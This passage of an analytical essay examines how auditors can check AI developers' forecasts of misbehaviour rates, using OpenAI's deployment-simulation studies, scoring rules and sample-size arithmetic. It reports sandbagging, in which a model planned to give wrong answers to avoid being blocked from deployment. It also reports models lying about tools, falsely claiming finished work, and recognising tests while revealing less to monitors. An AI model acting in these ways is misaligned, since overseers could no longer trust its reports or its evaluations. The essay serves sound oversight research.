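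There is less evidence of strategic underperformance. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers to stay below 50%, then the possibility that this was a test of its ethics, and it submitted the correct answers. Damani and colleagues' collapsed models failed on purpose in the sense that training selected failure because it earned more reward, but they could not choose when to fail and did not try to hide it. None of these studies found a deployed model that understated its chance of success and then underperformed to match.

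Overconfidence may make it harder for a model to deliberately hit a target score. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but expects to solve 90, and wants to score exactly 50. It deliberately fails 40 of the 90 tasks it expects to solve and tries the other 50. If it can solve two thirds of those, it scores about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect that the models they tested would undershoot by a large and probably detectable margin. This protection weakens as models get better at predicting their own success.

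A tester can check more directly whether a model controls its outcomes by giving the same tasks to two groups of copies of the model and asking only one group for a forecast first. A difference in success rates would show that stating a forecast changes the outcome. Equal rates would not rule out that the model underperforms in both groups.

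## What can an auditor conclude from a developer's forecast of failure rates?

A developer can also forecast how often its model will misbehave once people use it. The forecaster is then the developer, the tester is an auditor, and each forecast is a rate, such as 2 failures per 100,000 replies. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for making such forecasts, called deployment simulation, along with a test of its accuracy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

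1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies that show it. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

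The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and the rest included lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry before its release in March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the forecasts as pre-registered without mentioning the change.

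The table gives some of the new forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, next to the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
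| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The simplest rival forecast is that every rate will be the same as last time. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this forecast by average log score over the 20 categories. They then calculated a p-value, which is how often the simulation would do at least this well if each category's difference in score were equally likely to favour either method. A small p-value would be evidence that the simulation is better. They ran the same test against forecasts based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which had led earlier models to misbehave.

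| Version of the analysis | p-value against last time's rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts filed on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors, with the outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One of the errors was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, making the simple forecast look much worse than it was. In the corrected analysis, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

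For these 20 categories, last time's rates were clearly the better forecast by log score. They gave the observed counts a vastly higher total probability, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparative test would choose them. The evidence that either method would also win in other categories is weak (p = 0.66), because three categories dominate the average. Last time's rates did much better on two of these, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, while the simulation did much better on the third, lying about tools.

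The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts got 7 right. Three of the prompts' six failures were ties, because the prompts produced no extremist content from any model.

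Only four of the 13 changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Williams and colleagues analysed the other nine in retrospect. An auditor also can't know before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous release's rates. The simulation came within a factor of two of the real rate in 15 categories, and the previous release's rates did so in 13.

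If the auditor treated the simulation's rates as exact, a 5% test would reject at least ten of the 20 forecasts as too low. With hundreds of thousands of conversations, even a modest error in a common category is far larger than chance would produce. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how large an error must be to matter, such as a factor of two.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users behave differently with the new model or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Any gap between the simulated and real rates then had to come from either the simulation or chance.

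The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the software produced replies differently from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor, but only later forecasts can show how much the fix helps.

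### Does the model recognise the simulation?

A forecast based on a simulation is useful only if the model behaves in the simulation as it does with real users. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
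|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Conventional tests | 99–100% | 0.8–76% |

By these measures, GPT-5.2 had little chance of behaving well only in the simulation.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they may take hundreds of actions that change files or contact other services. OpenAI has another language model invent the results of these actions. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to outside services. A judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the model simulated results without these resources.

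The agreement was weaker for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mix of models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast failure rate will be too low no matter how many tasks OpenAI simulates.

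Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% without the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. This is reassuring only to the extent that Astra's awareness of a test appears in its reasoning.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break OpenAI's harassment policy. It warned that the forecasting method was experimental and sometimes had significant biases.

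Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the method had changed too much to compare these forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI said it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

In the same card, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. Most of the drop probably came from the way OpenAI measured harassment, because it found no significant change when it simulated both models with the new method.

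To avoid such problems, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. For example, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. This comparison removes any bias that affects both models equally, but the auditor still needs real rates to check the predicted change. OpenAI reported a rough check of this kind for coding agents inside the company. The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use found increases of similar size.

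### How many cases are enough?

The most serious failures are usually rare, which makes forecasts of them hard to refute. Suppose a developer forecasts 2 failures per 100,000 replies and the auditor checks 100,000 random replies. If the forecast is right, the auditor will find five or more failures 5.3% of the time and six or more 1.7% of the time. A test that rejects a correct forecast at most 5% of the time can therefore reject this one only if the auditor finds six or more failures.

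If the true rate is three times the forecast, the auditor should expect six failures but will find five or fewer about 45% of the time. The forecast then passes. More cases help considerably:

| Replies checked | Failures expected under the forecast | Failures needed to reject | Chance of missing a doubled rate | Chance of missing a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 6 | 79% | 45% |
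| 200,000 | 4 | 9 | 59% | 16% |
| 300,000 | 6 | 11 | 35% | 3% |
| 500,000 | 10 | 16 | 16% | 0.2% |

If an auditor finds no failures in *n* random cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* produces no failures about 5% of the time. In the simulation of GPT-6 Astra, the monitor found no actions at its highest level of severity (misbehaviour as part of a broader plan) in 54,218 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5.5 per 100,000. OpenAI would need about 30 million tasks without such an action to lower that limit to one in 10 million.

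Williams and colleagues used similar arithmetic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should occur about 20 times, and has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

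The search found no new misbehavior, but an auditor can conclude that there was none only if the search would have detected it. The evidence that it would is a single retrospective case, in which the same kind of search would have found calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this case doesn't show that the search would detect rarer misbehavior.

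### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extract more information from each test prompt in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mainly from Anthropic. A language model's replies vary at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply in one test might still get a dangerous one once in a million tries. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous reply to each prompt, then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

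Suppose only one prompt in *n* has a chance of *p* or higher of producing a dangerous reply. Researchers have found that −ln *p* typically falls as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks it by the same proportion. For example, if *p* is one in a million for one prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for one prompt in 1,000, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, −ln *p* will be 6.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000. Those values correspond to chances of 0.2% and 1.7%, although nobody has yet tested a prompt that risky.

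In one experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast misuse using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An auditor should worry most about forecasts that are too low, because they give false reassurance.

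The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. It can't account for new kinds of attack that users discover. It also bases the trend on the ten riskiest test prompts, so the forecast can change a lot with a different set of prompts.

### A forecast for one release

The theorems about manipulable tests are of little use to a developer who makes a single forecast. Suppose the auditor draws at random from all the replies the model gives in its first month. The replies may depend on the news, the season or users copying each other, but each random draw has the same chance of being a failure, namely the share of failures in the whole month. The outcomes therefore follow a process with one unknown rate, and a finite test can expose a forecaster who doesn't know that rate. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply, because this auditor needn't be fair to forecasters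 who believe in other kinds of process.

The auditor must control how the cases are drawn. If the auditor takes the first 100,000 replies, one group of users might cause a burst of failures, which would violate the assumption that every case has the same failure rate. The developer must also commit to one rate. A forecast that the rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% describes an exchangeable process, and a developer can manipulate any finite test of such claims.

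Hedging doesn't help the developer either, because the developer states all 20 rates before seeing any outcome.

An uninformed developer can still make a good guess by repeating the rates measured last time. An auditor who accepted any forecast within a factor of two would have passed 13 of 20 such guesses for GPT-5.4. To show that a simulation adds knowledge, the developer has to beat the old rates, preferably by a margin fixed in advance. The margin helps because a developer who only nudges the old rates up or down at random will beat them about half the time if rises and falls are equally common, but rarely by much.

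### A series of releases

Over many releases, the developer gets feedback, because it learns one model's real rates before forecasting the next model's. The auditor also can no longer assume a fixed rate. A new training method can create a behaviour that no earlier model showed, as happened with calculator hacking, and nobody knows a law that governs such changes. If the auditor wants a test that is fair whatever that law may be, Sandroni's theorem applies again.

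Hedging strategies would take a long time to guarantee a good record. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and, for each one, states the probability that each of 20 failure rates will rise. This gives 80 forecasts a year. Hart's bound guarantees an average calibration error of at most 10 percentage points after 760 rounds, which would take more than nine years. Even this assumes that the developer learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next.

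The developer may not need a guarantee, though. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content that Williams and colleagues report, 14 were increases. A forecaster who always gave a 50% chance of an increase would have been calibrated to within two percentage points without showing any knowledge of which rates would rise. The simulation predicted the direction of 20 changes correctly, which is better evidence of such knowledge.

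Ranges are even easier to game. Suppose the developer must give ranges that contain the real rate 90% of the time. The developer can give a range of 0% to 100% for 18 of the 20 categories and 99% to 100% for the other two. As long as the model fails less than 99% of the time in those two, exactly 90% of the ranges will be correct after every release.

A proper scoring rule that also accounts for the width of the ranges would give this developer a very poor score, and it gives an informed developer no reason to misreport. An auditor can also compare the scores with a baseline to see whether the developer is learning anything from one release to the next.

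The log score that Williams and colleagues used is proper, but common failures dominate its average. GPT-5.4's real rate of extremist content was 3.5 times the forecast, a larger relative error than the factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts. But the error for fabricated facts worsened the log score about 40 times as much, because fabricated facts are much more common. An auditor who cares more about rare, severe failures should score them separately or give them more weight.

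### A rival forecast from public data

An outside auditor can make a rival forecast without access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in real use.

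Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In a related analysis of three models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 64% of the time.

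Most WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble agent work. In six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the others. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to only 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

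These errors are too large for a precise audit, but the auditor can still compare the developer's forecast with an independent public forecast. If the auditor keeps it sealed, the developer can't tailor a forecast to beat it. A large disagreement between the two forecasts in a category suggests that the category needs more checking. After the release, the auditor can use the real rates to tell which forecast was closer, but not whether either was good enough.

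Someone must first show that WildChat predicts the behaviour of the models under audit, and so far OpenAI has shown this only for its own models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies, but they used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### What the developer controls

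In OpenAI's study, the company chose the categories, supplied the grader and ran the service that produced the outcomes. A weather forecaster has no such control over what counts as rain, how it is measured or whether it falls. None of the theorems protects an auditor when the forecaster has this control.

The choice of data limits what a forecast covers. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software that uses the models directly, and conversations with attached files. An auditor could conclude little about the excluded conversations even if the forecast for the rest were perfect.

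If the same grader makes the forecast and checks the outcome, its errors can cancel out. A lenient grader will find few failures in the simulation and equally few in real use, so the forecast looks accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

False alarms also make an increase in the failure rate harder to detect. Suppose the true rate of a failure is 2 per 100,000 replies and the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000. The expected number of flags in 100,000 replies is then 12, and it rises only to 16 if the true rate triples. A 5% test on that many replies would miss this change 74% of the time, compared with 45% if there were no false alarms.

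The grader may also work less well on a new model. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The monitor read each model's reasoning to judge its behaviour, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better. Auditors can check for such problems by having people or a different company's model grade a random sample of replies, including ones that the developer's grader passed.

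The developer can also change the outcomes after making the forecast, for instance by adjusting filters or the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because of such adjustments. If a developer forecasts 20 failures per 100,000 and the model produces only 10, loosening a filter would make the forecast more accurate. The auditor should therefore set a limit on the failure rate itself, separate from any reward for accuracy, and ask for a record of every change made during the test period.

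Release decisions also affect the record. If the developer releases only models with low forecasts, some of those forecasts will be low by chance, so the real failure rates of the released models will tend to exceed the forecasts even if the method is unbiased over all models. The auditor should count the forecasts for models that the developer held back, although nobody can check them against real use.

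Finally, the auditor needs the developer's measurement method as well as its dated forecasts. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 forecasts before anyone could know the outcomes, but couldn't check them fairly three months later. A developer who freezes a forecast should also deposit the grading instructions and a working copy of the software with the auditor. The auditor can then measure the real rates in the same way, even if the developer has since adopted a better method.
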